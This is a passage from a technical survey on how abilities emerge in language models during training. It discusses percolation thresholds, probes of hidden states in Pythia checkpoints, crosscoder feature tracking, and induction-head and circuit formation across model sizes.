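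The same behaviour can also come from different circuits. In three 12-layer transformers trained on three-step chains, the first useful head in each linked the two symbols of each pair, but the rest of the circuit differed. All three used four heads, although three would have been enough.

Muşat considers the task a very strong counterargument to the claim by Schaeffer and colleagues that emergent abilities may be a mirage. The task shows that an ability can be absent for a reason unrelated to the metric, since a transformer with too few layers cannot contain the mechanism. But the bound on the number of layers is too low to explain why some abilities appear only in models with billions of parameters. By this formula alone, 12 layers might be enough for a chain of more than 265,000 steps.

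The circuits models actually learn are less efficient. In the 24-layer transformer, each step after the first took one more layer, which is closer to Wei and colleagues' suggestion that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of steps. Such a model could run out of layers on much shorter chains than the bound implies.

Width can matter as well as depth. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) compares four small transformers on a formal-language task. All four were perfect on strings of up to 12 symbols, the longest in training. A two-layer model with about 58,000 parameters fell to near chance on strings of 50 symbols, while a wider two-layer model with about 166,000 parameters stayed perfect up to 1,000. However, only one model was above this jump in performance, which is weak evidence of a minimum width because the results of Zhao and colleagues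 varied so much between random seeds.

### From formal languages to natural text

Lubana and colleagues' language produces one clear onset partly because its ten classes are the same size and occur equally often, so they all reach the threshold at about the same time. Classes in natural language vary widely. By the same formula, a class with 10 entities and 100 properties needs about 32 links, and one with 1,000 entities and 10,000 properties needs about 3,200. Even if each class had its own onset, scores on a benchmark covering many classes could improve gradually, like the loss in the quantization model.

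Words within a class also differ in how many others they occur with. The general formula for the percolation threshold is

p_c = √(⟨k⟩₁⟨k⟩₂ / (⟨k(k−1)⟩₁⟨k(k−1)⟩₂)),

where k is the number of links a word could have, the angle brackets stand for averages, and the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to entities and properties. The best-connected words contribute most to the average of k(k−1), so a few words that combine with almost everything lower the threshold.

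The distribution of links between words can also soften the onset. If the share of words with k links falls as k^(−γ), with γ between 3 and 4, the large cluster grows as (p − p_c)^(1/(γ−3)) above the threshold p_c. At γ = 3.5 it grows with the square of the distance past the threshold, so the curve has no sharp bend there. The percolation account therefore does not always predict a sudden ability, because the sharpness of the onset depends on the statistics of the text.

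*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses percolation to model natural data. It links neighbouring data points if the same function works for both. A network can generalise between linked points but can only memorise a point without links.

*Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) develops this into a method for generating artificial datasets. The method sets the probability that a data point exists to exactly the percolation threshold, which produces clusters of all sizes. The number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), so clusters ten times as large are about 316 times as rare. A tree of hidden variables divides each cluster into smaller and smaller groups, and these variables determine the value a network has to predict.

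Such data has several features of natural data that Lubana and colleagues' language lacks, including power laws and categories within categories. A grammar describes how a whole is made of parts, such as a sentence made of phrases, while the tree describes how a class divides into subclasses, such as animals into mammals and mammals into dogs. Brill and Carlson trained networks on their data and found that simple probes could recover the hidden variables from the networks' activations, so the networks learn to represent this structure internally.

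The 2026 work makes it more plausible that natural data consists of clusters that a network can learn. It does not test when abilities appear, so it does not show that they appear when training crosses a percolation threshold. In Brill and Carlson's datasets the threshold is a fixed property of the data, whereas in Lubana and colleagues' theory the model passes it as it sees more pairs.

Muşat's results suggest another way the training text could affect that timing. None of the models learned to follow chains when only the final answer counted towards the loss. Natural text contains problems of varying difficulty, including short chains that could teach a model the first steps of a longer one. Whether an ability appears may therefore depend on whether the training text includes easier versions of the task, as well as on how often it includes the full task.

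Lubana and colleagues propose testing their account on Pythia checkpoints, beginning with abilities that require a model to combine facts in new ways. Researchers could choose a class of words, find when enough of its pairs have appeared in the training text, and check whether the model begins to accept unseen pairs soon afterwards. They could count the pairs because the order of Pythia's training data is known. Deciding which words belong to a class would be harder, since natural language has no list of valid pairs to check against.

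## Probes of hidden states before an ability appears

The experiments on formal languages mostly used a model's outputs to infer what it had learned. A probe reads the hidden states directly. If it recovers the right answer at a checkpoint where the model still answers at chance, part of the mechanism probably formed before the ability appeared.

### How to train and check a probe

*Learning to Read Out* tests whether a model knows the number of a subject with 320 prompts. They combine 20 nouns, in the singular and the plural, with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". The model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". At each checkpoint, the researchers run the prompts through the model and save the last hidden state h for each one. They then fit a logistic regression, which looks for weights v and a constant b such that

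P(plural) = 1/(1 + exp(−(v·h + b)))

is high for plural subjects and low for singular ones. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the probe can only draw a flat boundary through the space of hidden states.

Each hidden state contains thousands of numbers and there are only 320 prompts, so a probe can fit its training prompts perfectly even if the labels are meaningless. The researchers therefore score it only on prompts they left out of its training. When they split the prompts, they also keep "key" and "keys" in the same group, so that the probe can't succeed by memorizing individual nouns.

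A probe's high accuracy on new prompts can have causes other than learning. Probing the untrained model shows how much information survives in a network with random weights. In one test, the model has to complete "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to" with "Jane". Before any training, a probe could tell with 92 per cent accuracy whether the answer was the first or the second name, presumably because even a random network keeps some information about which words occurred where. Near-perfect probe accuracy later in training is therefore weak evidence of learning on this task.

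Another control trains the same classifier on a list of the words in each prompt, instead of the model's hidden states, to check whether the words alone predict the answer. A third trains the probe on shuffled labels, to measure its accuracy when there is no real pattern to find. In these tests, the probes with shuffled labels stayed below 56 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. The word-list probe also stayed near chance on simple agreement.

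Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is available. The probe learns its direction v from labels the researchers supply, and the model may never use that direction.

### Why the output can lag behind the hidden state

Only the readout comes after the last hidden state, h. The model's choice between "are" and "is" therefore depends on the sign of h·d, where d is the readout row for "are" minus the row for "is". If d does not point along the direction that separates plural from singular subjects, the model can't choose the verb using the information in h about whether the subject is plural.

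Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers. The first is always 1, and the second is 2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones. Early in training, d is (−1, 0.2), so the margin h·d is −0.6 for plural subjects and −1.4 for singular ones. Because both margins are negative, the model always scores "is" above "are" and gets half the prompts right. A probe that reads the second number gets all of them right.

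Later, the hidden state for plural subjects has become (1, 3) and d has become (−0.5, 0.6), which gives a margin of 1.3. The margin has risen by 1.9. The equation for the change in a token's score also applies to the difference between two scores, and it divides this rise into three parts:

- the changed hidden state: Δh·d = 0.2
- the changed readout: h·Δd = 1.3
- both changing together: Δh·Δd = 0.4.

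With only the new hidden state, the model would still be wrong, with a margin of −0.4, but with only the new readout it would be right, with a margin of 0.7. The researchers measure the middle term in real models with a readout swap, scoring one checkpoint's hidden states with another checkpoint's readout.

### Subject number in two Pythia models

The researchers compared the probe's accuracy with the model's at a series of checkpoints of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B. They also tried the readouts of other checkpoints, except the final one, and recorded the best accuracy. The table lists the tasks on which a probe of the untrained model scored close to chance, so a high score must reflect learning.

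| Model | Example of the task | Probe, untrained | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Model, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B | The keys to the cabinet **are** | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B | The judge by the street **appears** | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 6.9B | Katherine can't help **herself** | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
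| 1B | The keys to the cabinet **are** | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1B | The judge by the street **appears** | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 1B | The author that admires the senators **likes** | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

In every agreement task, a probe could decode subject number from the hidden states at step 512, when the model still performed at or below chance. With reflexive pronouns such as "herself", the probe and the model improved together, so probes do not always succeed before the model does.

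In the column for the other readouts, none of the later readouts tested did better than chance at extracting the right verb from the hidden states of step 512. If the model had only needed a better readout, one of them should have succeeded. The hidden states must therefore have changed too, so that subject number lay along a direction that the readout could use. Because both the hidden states and the readout changed, this is closer to a new connection between existing information and the output than to a pure case of information newly read out.

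By step 1,000, Pythia-1B's hidden states were easier to read. The model got 80 per cent of the simple prompts right with its own readout and 92.5 per cent with the final readout. Rotating the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible reduced accuracy to 56.6 per cent. A rotation doesn't change the rows' positions relative to one another, so the improvement depended on the final readout's orientation.

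The length of the lead is also uncertain. Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, and the model had begun to improve on simple agreement by step 1,000. The output could have followed the probe by a few steps or by several hundred.

Readout swaps give clearer evidence of a lag on ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, applying the step-1,000 readout to Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states lowered the average next-token loss by 1.50. Most of that gain came from languages with non-Latin scripts, and English supplied 2.3 per cent of the tokens. For English, the best readout lowered the loss by only 0.05, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73. The lag was therefore small in English, the language of the agreement tests and of most of Pythia's training data.

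### When the readout learns

To find out when the readout itself changes, the researchers used a crosscoder, which describes many vectors as combinations of a shared set of directions, called features, with only a few active in each vector. The set of features stays the same across checkpoints, but each feature's direction and strength can change. The vectors here are the readout's rows, so the crosscoder needs only the saved weights.

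They then combined six measures of how much the features changed from one checkpoint to the next. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the combined score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. The peak was higher than would be expected if the six measures had peaked independently (p = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest). In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked 1 to 3 per cent of the way through the main training stage, but that peak could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

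The readout's rows also became organised by meaning around this time. The researchers trained a probe for each of 35 categories from the WordNet dictionary, such as nouns for animals, to recognise the category's members from their rows. In Pythia-160M, median accuracy rose from 50 per cent before training to 87 per cent at the end, and 33 of the 35 categories improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. Keeping variants such as "dog" and "Dog" in the same half of the data lowered the final median to 84 per cent but did not change the early rise.

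A few features of the final readout were enough to distinguish "are" from "is". A reconstruction of that readout, applied to Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 1,000, got 90 per cent of the prompts right. Removing eight selected features reduced this to 48.7 per cent, while keeping only those eight gave 93.8 per cent. Removing eight randomly chosen similar features had no such effect. The same method found no small set of features for the task with Lisa and Jane.

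The agreement onset and the readout's reorganisation overlap in time, but this does not show that one caused the other. The researchers therefore trained models with 31 million parameters from the same initial weights and on the same text, changing only the readout's learning rate. The readout's median feature reached full strength at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate and step 32 with four times the normal rate.

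Early in training, the model's own accuracy also lagged further behind that of a probe on the hidden state when the readout's learning rate was lower. This gap had closed by step 2,048 at the slow rate and by step 1,024 at the normal and fast rates. At step 128, the model with the fast readout had a loss 1.20 lower than the one with the normal rate, but the final losses of all the runs were within 0.06 of one another.

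This supports the idea that the readout can limit the output, but the probe in these runs predicted how common the next token was, not subject number. Each setting was run once, and the readout held about 42 per cent of the parameters, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B. From step 2,048 the models also outperformed the probe, so the probe's accuracy was not an upper limit on the information in the hidden states.

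The work is limited as evidence about emergent abilities because it covers only a few choices between two words, mostly in the first 1 per cent of training. Preferring the correct word to one alternative is also a low standard. At the end of training, Pythia-6.9B preferred the correct verb in 75 per cent of sentences like "The author that admires the senators likes", but it never ranked that verb first in the whole vocabulary. A probe got all of these sentences right. A model's output may therefore reflect only part of the information available inside it, and a forecast based on the probe alone would have overestimated the model's performance.

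### Eight tasks learned by small transformers

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on a wider range of tasks: copying, reversing, comparing, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each model was trained on all the tasks at once, at three levels of difficulty. Billa counts a task as acquired when accuracy reaches 50 per cent and stays there for three consecutive checkpoints. Early checkpoints are only 100 steps apart, so Billa can detect much shorter leads than would be possible with Pythia.

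At each checkpoint, Billa trained a probe to predict the next character of the answer from the last layer's hidden state. The probe did better than the model on all eight tasks at the last checkpoint before acquisition, in each of the five sizes tested with probes. These are the results for the model with 85 million parameters at the middle level of difficulty:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
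|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Reversing | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Comparing | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Parity | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Sorting | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Addition | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Modular arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Multiplication | 0.47 | 0.77 |

The two columns measure different things, as Billa notes. The model has to get the whole answer right, while the probe gets credit for each correct character. Schaeffer and colleagues described this effect. If errors are independent, a probe that gets 77 per cent of characters right would get only 27 per cent of five-digit answers right. For addition, 84 per cent per character gives 59 per cent on three-digit answers, not far above the model's 48 per cent.

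Parity is an even weaker case. The model spells out its answer as ODD or EVEN, so the first letter determines the rest. A probe that guessed the first letter and then spelled the word correctly would get six letters in seven right on average, or 86 per cent. If the reported scores average over all the letters, the probe's 88 per cent is hardly evidence that the hidden states contained the parity. Billa also acknowledges that some probes, such as those for comparing numbers, score highly on an untrained model. A better test would compare the probe's accuracy with the model's own accuracy per character, and subtract the accuracy a probe reaches on a model with random weights.

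The study's other main finding concerns how many directions the hidden states occupy. A measure called RankMe takes the singular values of the hidden states on one task, which describe how far the states spread in each direction, and divides each by their total to get a share p_i. It is then

RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

RankMe is k if the states spread equally in k directions. In all the models, RankMe fell sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Its lowest value for modular arithmetic was about 2 at every model size, perhaps because numbers that wrap around fit on a circle, which needs only two dimensions.

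At the middle level of difficulty, RankMe reached its low point before the model learned the task in all 54 combinations of three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), six model sizes and three random seeds. This order is not surprising, because the low point came early on every task and the hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn. Among tasks of similar difficulty, RankMe did not predict which the model would learn first. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, also found a common sequence of changes in the hidden states of OLMo and Pythia, which suggests that the early fall and recovery are a general feature of training.

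Whether the low point comes before acquisition also depends on the metric. Billa also dated acquisition by the log-probability of the correct answer, which passed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50 per cent. With this earlier date, the low point came first in only 22 per cent of cases for the 85-million-parameter model. Billa rejects the date because accuracy was still between 0 and 15 per cent at the time. That is a reasonable way to decide when a model can do the task, but an early rise in the probability of correct answers is still important evidence about whether a mechanism was already growing. It needs to be compared with the probability of wrong answers.

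Pythia-2.8B had the same early fall in RankMe on a test of logical deduction. RankMe was lowest at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, while accuracy was zero until at least step 10,000 and reached 24 per cent around step 50,000. Billa counts this as a lead of about 49,000 steps. However, RankMe had a similar low point on easier tests, so the fall is not a specific sign that the model was about to learn deduction. Freezing layers during the fall affected later learning differently depending on the random seed, so it remains unclear whether the fall matters.

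### Frozen and fine-tuned models of different sizes

Probes can also compare finished models of different sizes. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested whether models learn who did what to whom just by predicting text. They trained four transformers on Wikipedia articles, then had each model mark where the answer to a question such as "Who took a walk?" begins and ends in a sentence such as "The dog took a long walk in the park".

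They compared three conditions. In one, the transformer's layers keep their random initial weights. In another, the layers have learned from Wikipedia but remain frozen while a small linear component learns to mark the answers. In the third, the whole model trains on the questions. The scores are F1, a percentage that measures the overlap between the predicted and the correct words:

| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Random layers | Frozen layers | Fully fine-tuned | Share of the gain from frozen layers |
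|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

The last column gives the frozen model's gain over the random model as a fraction of the fully fine-tuned model's gain. For the smallest model, this is (36.4 − 24.2)/(44.6 − 24.2) = 0.60. So roughly half of the improvement required no change to the layers. The share falls with size because fine-tuning adds more in larger models, not because the frozen layers contain less.

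The frozen condition is not a pure probe, because Griffiths and Musolesi kept training the embeddings, which turn each token into its first vector, along with the linear component. They did so because the input contained a separator that the models had not been trained on in that role. An embedding is the same wherever a word occurs, so it can't by itself distinguish "the dog bit the child" from "the child bit the dog". But updated embeddings could change what the frozen layers compute. When Griffiths and Musolesi probed individual layers without adapting the embeddings, F1 ranged from 10 to 26 per cent. They trained those probes on only 500 examples, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

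With the models frozen, performance rose gradually across a 140-fold increase in size, with no apparent threshold. This fits a mechanism that strengthens with size better than one that forms suddenly at a particular size, though the study may have missed the onset because even the smallest model performed well above the random one. The study also compared finished models rather than checkpoints, and models can hold similar information without using similar mechanisms. Disabling neurons that respond to the person or thing performing an action hurt small models' performance on questions about who or what performed it, but in large models these neurons seemed to interfere. Neurons that respond to times mattered at every size.

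### Features followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

A probe tests only for properties that researchers choose in advance. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) instead used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into features without labels, and reported clear thresholds in training time and model size at which features for particular concepts appear. But sparse autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce separate lists of features, which are difficult to match. Crosscoders avoid this problem by using a single list for all checkpoints.

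Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. For a token x, let a^t(x) be the hidden state at checkpoint t. The crosscoder combines the hidden states from all the checkpoints into one list of feature activations,

f(x) = σ(Σ_t E^t a^t(x) + b),

where E^t is a matrix for checkpoint t, b is a constant vector, and σ sets most of the activations to zero. It then reconstructs each hidden state as D^t f(x) + c^t. Column i of D^t is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t, and the length of that column measures the feature's strength. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features. A feature that contributes nothing at a checkpoint should therefore have a length near zero there.

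Most of the features fell into two groups. Some existed in the random initial network, dipped around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form later, mostly around step 1,000, and reached full strength at various times after that. Some of this second group grew abruptly and others gradually, and most then persisted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared first, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features sensitive to wider context and features for repeated text, of the kind that induction heads use, appeared later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from Pythia-160M. The more complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.31).

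The features' directions also changed around step 1,000, and for most features the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Later changes were slower. A similar change in the last layer could explain why no intermediate readout could find subject number in the hidden states of step 512. The information may have been there, but along a direction that was about to change. Whether such a feature is new or old is partly a matter of definition. It responds to the same text as before, which suggests that an existing feature was strengthened, but any later component that uses it has to learn a new direction.

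Crosscoders may exaggerate how suddenly a feature appears. The penalty for using many features could push a weak early version of a feature towards zero, and a feature that forms between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 will look sudden even if it grew gradually. The mixture of steep and gradual growth at later checkpoints is more reliable, because the data there show whether a feature took several checkpoints to develop.

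Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked which features matter for a task at each stage of training. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from billion-parameter Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set the feature to zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect, using the size of the effect at each checkpoint. In a triplet, a feature with shares of 0, 1 and 0 matters only at the middle checkpoint.

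In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features responded to particular words or word endings, such as "woman" or the "-ans" in "vans". The influence of one of these faded over training, with shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. By 4 billion tokens, broader features had become important, including one for plural nouns that describe people, with shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the same points. A feature for prepositions mattered almost only at 286 billion tokens, long after accuracy had levelled off.

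The features behind agreement changed both during the onset and afterwards, while accuracy after the onset stayed about the same, so agreement did not rest on one mechanism that simply grew stronger. Many new features replaced or refined features that already served the same purpose, so the appearance of new features is not enough to predict a new ability. In BLOOM, a model trained on text in many languages, features shared between languages later replaced some features for a single language. Overlap increased most for languages written in the Latin script, while more features remained specific to Arabic and Hindi.

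The evidence has limits. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints because performance or hidden states changed around them, and they say this choice can affect the conclusions. Three checkpoints can't show whether a feature grew suddenly between them. The researchers also labelled the features by hand and estimated most effects from gradients instead of removing each feature.

Their results also suggest caution about the agreement probe's early lead. At 1 billion tokens, or about step 512, Pythia-1B already seemed to handle some easier kinds of agreement, such as agreement with irregular plurals. The prompts about keys and cabinets are harder because they always place a singular noun just before the verb. The model may therefore have already been producing correct agreement in some sentences when the probe could recover subject number from others that the model got wrong.

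### Whether probe accuracy tracks learning

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) object that many studies treat a rise in probe accuracy as the moment when the model acquires a concept, though nobody has independently validated this assumption. The rise could instead reflect changes that make a concept easier for a linear classifier to read, or words that the probe can memorise more easily.

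To correct for memorisation, Wang and colleagues also train a probe on a control task in which each word has a random label. If the real probe scores 85 per cent and the control probe 60, the selectivity is 25 points. Selectivity still measures only what a classifier can recover, so they also propose Concept Energy, which measures whether the training loss is currently sensitive to the concept.

For each token, they calculate the gradient g of the next-token loss with respect to the hidden state. It indicates which small changes to the hidden state would affect the loss most. The probe's weights define one or more directions for the concept, which they collect in a matrix U. The share of the gradient in those directions is

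π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²,

where both sums run over a sample of tokens. If U has k directions and the hidden state has d numbers, k random directions would capture k/d of the gradient on average. Concept Energy is log₂(π/(k/d)) for the real probe minus the same quantity for the control probe.

Suppose a hidden state has 1,024 numbers and the concept has one direction. If that direction captures 1/128 of the gradient, it captures 8 times as much as a random one, and log₂8 = 3. If the control direction captures 1/512, the same calculation gives log₂2 = 1. The Concept Energy is the difference, 2, so the loss is four times as sensitive to the concept's direction as to the control's.

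Wang and colleagues measured 12 concepts, such as part of speech and word frequency, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. This order depends on which point in Concept Energy is compared with that rise. The highest peak came before it for 8 concepts in Pythia-410M and 7 in Pythia-1B. The point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before it for only 4 concepts in each model.

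Evidence from later in training supports the objection more strongly. Selectivity usually rose and then levelled off, but about 45 per cent of the Concept Energy curves for individual layers had more than one peak. A probe curve can therefore stay flat while the loss puts renewed pressure on the same concept. A model's output can also change while the information a probe recovers stays the same, and word frequency is a clear example. The models' predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 in Pythia-410M and step 128 in Pythia-1B, then moved away from them, but the probe could still recover word frequency just as well.

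Their own result on agreement shows how difficult dating can be. In Pythia-410M, the probe for subject number improved fastest around step 300, Concept Energy peaked around step 360, and the model's grammatical accuracy rose fastest around step 1,400. Some of the probe's early rise could come from learning to read the last word before the verb rather than the subject. A classifier that saw only that word got 84.7 per cent of the probe's sentences right, and the probe reached 93 per cent only after about 1,000 steps. Random labels do not correct for this, because the last word's connection to the verb is real. The probe and the test of the model also used different sentences.

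The objection weakens claims about when a model acquired a concept more than it weakens the finding at step 512 in the larger Pythia models. That finding compares a nearly perfect probe with a model performing at chance on the same prompts, so it doesn't depend on when the probe improved fastest. It shows that the information is available in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Concept Energy can't establish use either, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the loss can be sensitive to a direction that also carries something other than the concept.

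## Circuits followed through training and across model sizes

Circuit analysis identifies components that affect a model's output, which probing alone does not do. Researchers can repeat the analysis at many checkpoints to look for signs that the components behind an ability were already contributing before the ability appeared.

### Two heads that continue a repeated phrase

Induction heads are the case that made assembly plausible. Suppose that a text mentions "Marlow Street", and "Marlow" appears again a page later. A model can predict "Street" from the first mention, even if the name never occurred in its training data. Elhage and colleagues traced this behaviour to two attention heads in different layers:

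1. At "Street", a previous-token head attends to the token just before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream. The hidden state at "Street" now indicates that "Marlow" came before.
2. At the second "Marlow", an induction head in a later layer attends to positions whose hidden states indicate that "Marlow" came before. It copies "Street" from there, which raises the probability of "Street" as the next token.

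The two heads are connected only through the residual stream, and each is of little use for this task without the other. Their combined effect could therefore grow quickly from almost nothing to a large one even if each head changed gradually, just as it can with skills whose success rates multiply.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that induction heads form in a narrow window early in training, after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, models become much better at in-context learning, the use of earlier text in the prompt to improve later predictions. The pretraining loss also has a small bump at that point, although the formation of a mechanism is rarely visible in the average loss.

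Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text with its average loss on the 50th. The difference is larger when the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads reduced this difference. For larger models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved.

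Assembly predicts that a recognisable mechanism will appear just as performance jumps. But over a window of 3 billion tokens, the mechanism could also have grown rapidly from a weak beginning. If the previous-token head forms first, only the connection is new when the ability appears.

### How quickly induction heads form

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads at ten checkpoints in each of three models: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. The test sequences consist of filler with a random pair of tokens AB in the middle and a second A later. Xu measured each head's selectivity, which is its attention from the second A to B divided by its average attention to other positions. A head with no preference scores 1, and Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if it scores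 at least 50.

Xu also measured how many directions a head's outputs spread over, with a formula like that for RankMe but using squared singular values. These are the results for the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia-1B:

| Training tokens (billions) | Spread of the head's outputs | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
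| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

A separate check by Xu narrows the gap between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens. At step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, the highest selectivity of any head in the model was already 125. Strong induction therefore seems to have developed within about 500 steps, an interval for which Pythia has no public checkpoints. At the start of that interval, the head in the table already attended to B about four times as much as to other positions. This could be the weak early form we would expect if the mechanism strengthened during training, although attention alone does not show that the head affected the output.

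The head's outputs became much more varied before it showed any preference for B. Xu found that this measure of variety rose no later than selectivity in every final induction head examined in the three models. However, it poorly predicts which heads will become induction heads, because it also rises in heads that take on other roles.

OLMo-1B had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens of training. OLMoE had them by 20 billion, its earliest public checkpoint, so they may have formed much sooner. OLMo-1B underwent a larger change between 117 and 264 billion tokens, when the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token of the text rose from 7 to 70 per cent. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1 and the first token takes up the weight the head does not use elsewhere. The induction heads were in place long before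 this jump, so a sudden internal change is not necessarily the cause of a given ability.

### Four tasks in Pythia models of different sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They tested only behaviour in larger models, which had up to 12 billion parameters.

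| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | a number from 33 to 99 |
| Agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

For each prompt, the researchers made an altered version that has a different correct answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They scored each connection's importance by using gradients to approximate what would happen if it carried information from the altered prompt instead. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when all the others carried information from the altered prompt. They searched sets of up to 5 per cent of the model's connections.

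Models of different sizes acquired the abilities after similar numbers of training tokens, and beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

The main components appeared at the same time as the ability or just before it. Induction heads, which contribute to the greater-than task, formed soon after 2 billion training tokens, and the ability followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the indirect-object task, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are probably responsible for the onset of the abilities, and that a limit on how fast the heads form may explain why larger models learn no faster.

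The timing is good evidence that the components and the abilities are linked, but it doesn't show whether training assembled a new circuit or strengthened an existing one. To meet the 80 per cent criterion, a circuit has to preserve that share of the model's own performance. If the correct name's score is ahead by 3, the circuit has to preserve a lead of 2.4. If the lead is 0.05, the circuit has to preserve only 0.04, which could be noise. Tigges and colleagues therefore say that circuits found before the ability appears are generally not meaningful.

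They also measured each type of component only in heads that belonged to the circuit at that checkpoint, so a head that already copied names, but too weakly to enter the circuit, would have counted as zero. Scoring every head at every checkpoint, as Xu did for induction, would avoid this.

The tasks provide little evidence about abilities that only large models have. Every model except the 70-million-parameter one learned the indirect-object task, and most reached about the same final performance on all four tasks. Tigges and colleagues expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

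They see the shared timing as support for the quantization model, since all Pythia models were trained on the same data and would encounter examples of each skill equally often. But training on the same data could also give skills that improve gradually the same timing across models. The shared timing differs from Du and colleagues' result, in which models of different sizes acquire abilities at the same loss. A larger model usually has a lower loss after the same number of tokens, so the two patterns can't both hold exactly for one ability.

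### Changing heads, stable performance

The heads that perform a task can still change after a model has learned it. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence such as "11, 12", lost this behaviour towards the end of training as another head took it on, and performance remained stable.

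Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M solves the indirect-object task, to see whether the procedure had changed too. Heads in earlier layers detect that "John" occurs twice. Heads in later layers pass this information to the last position, where it makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Other heads directly lower the score of the repeated name.

The researchers then measured what share of the influence on each of these steps came from the expected heads, out of all the heads that could have affected it. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act directly on the names. They stayed stable from when the circuit had formed until the end of training. The same steps appeared in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences; for example, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type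 of head that detects repeated names.

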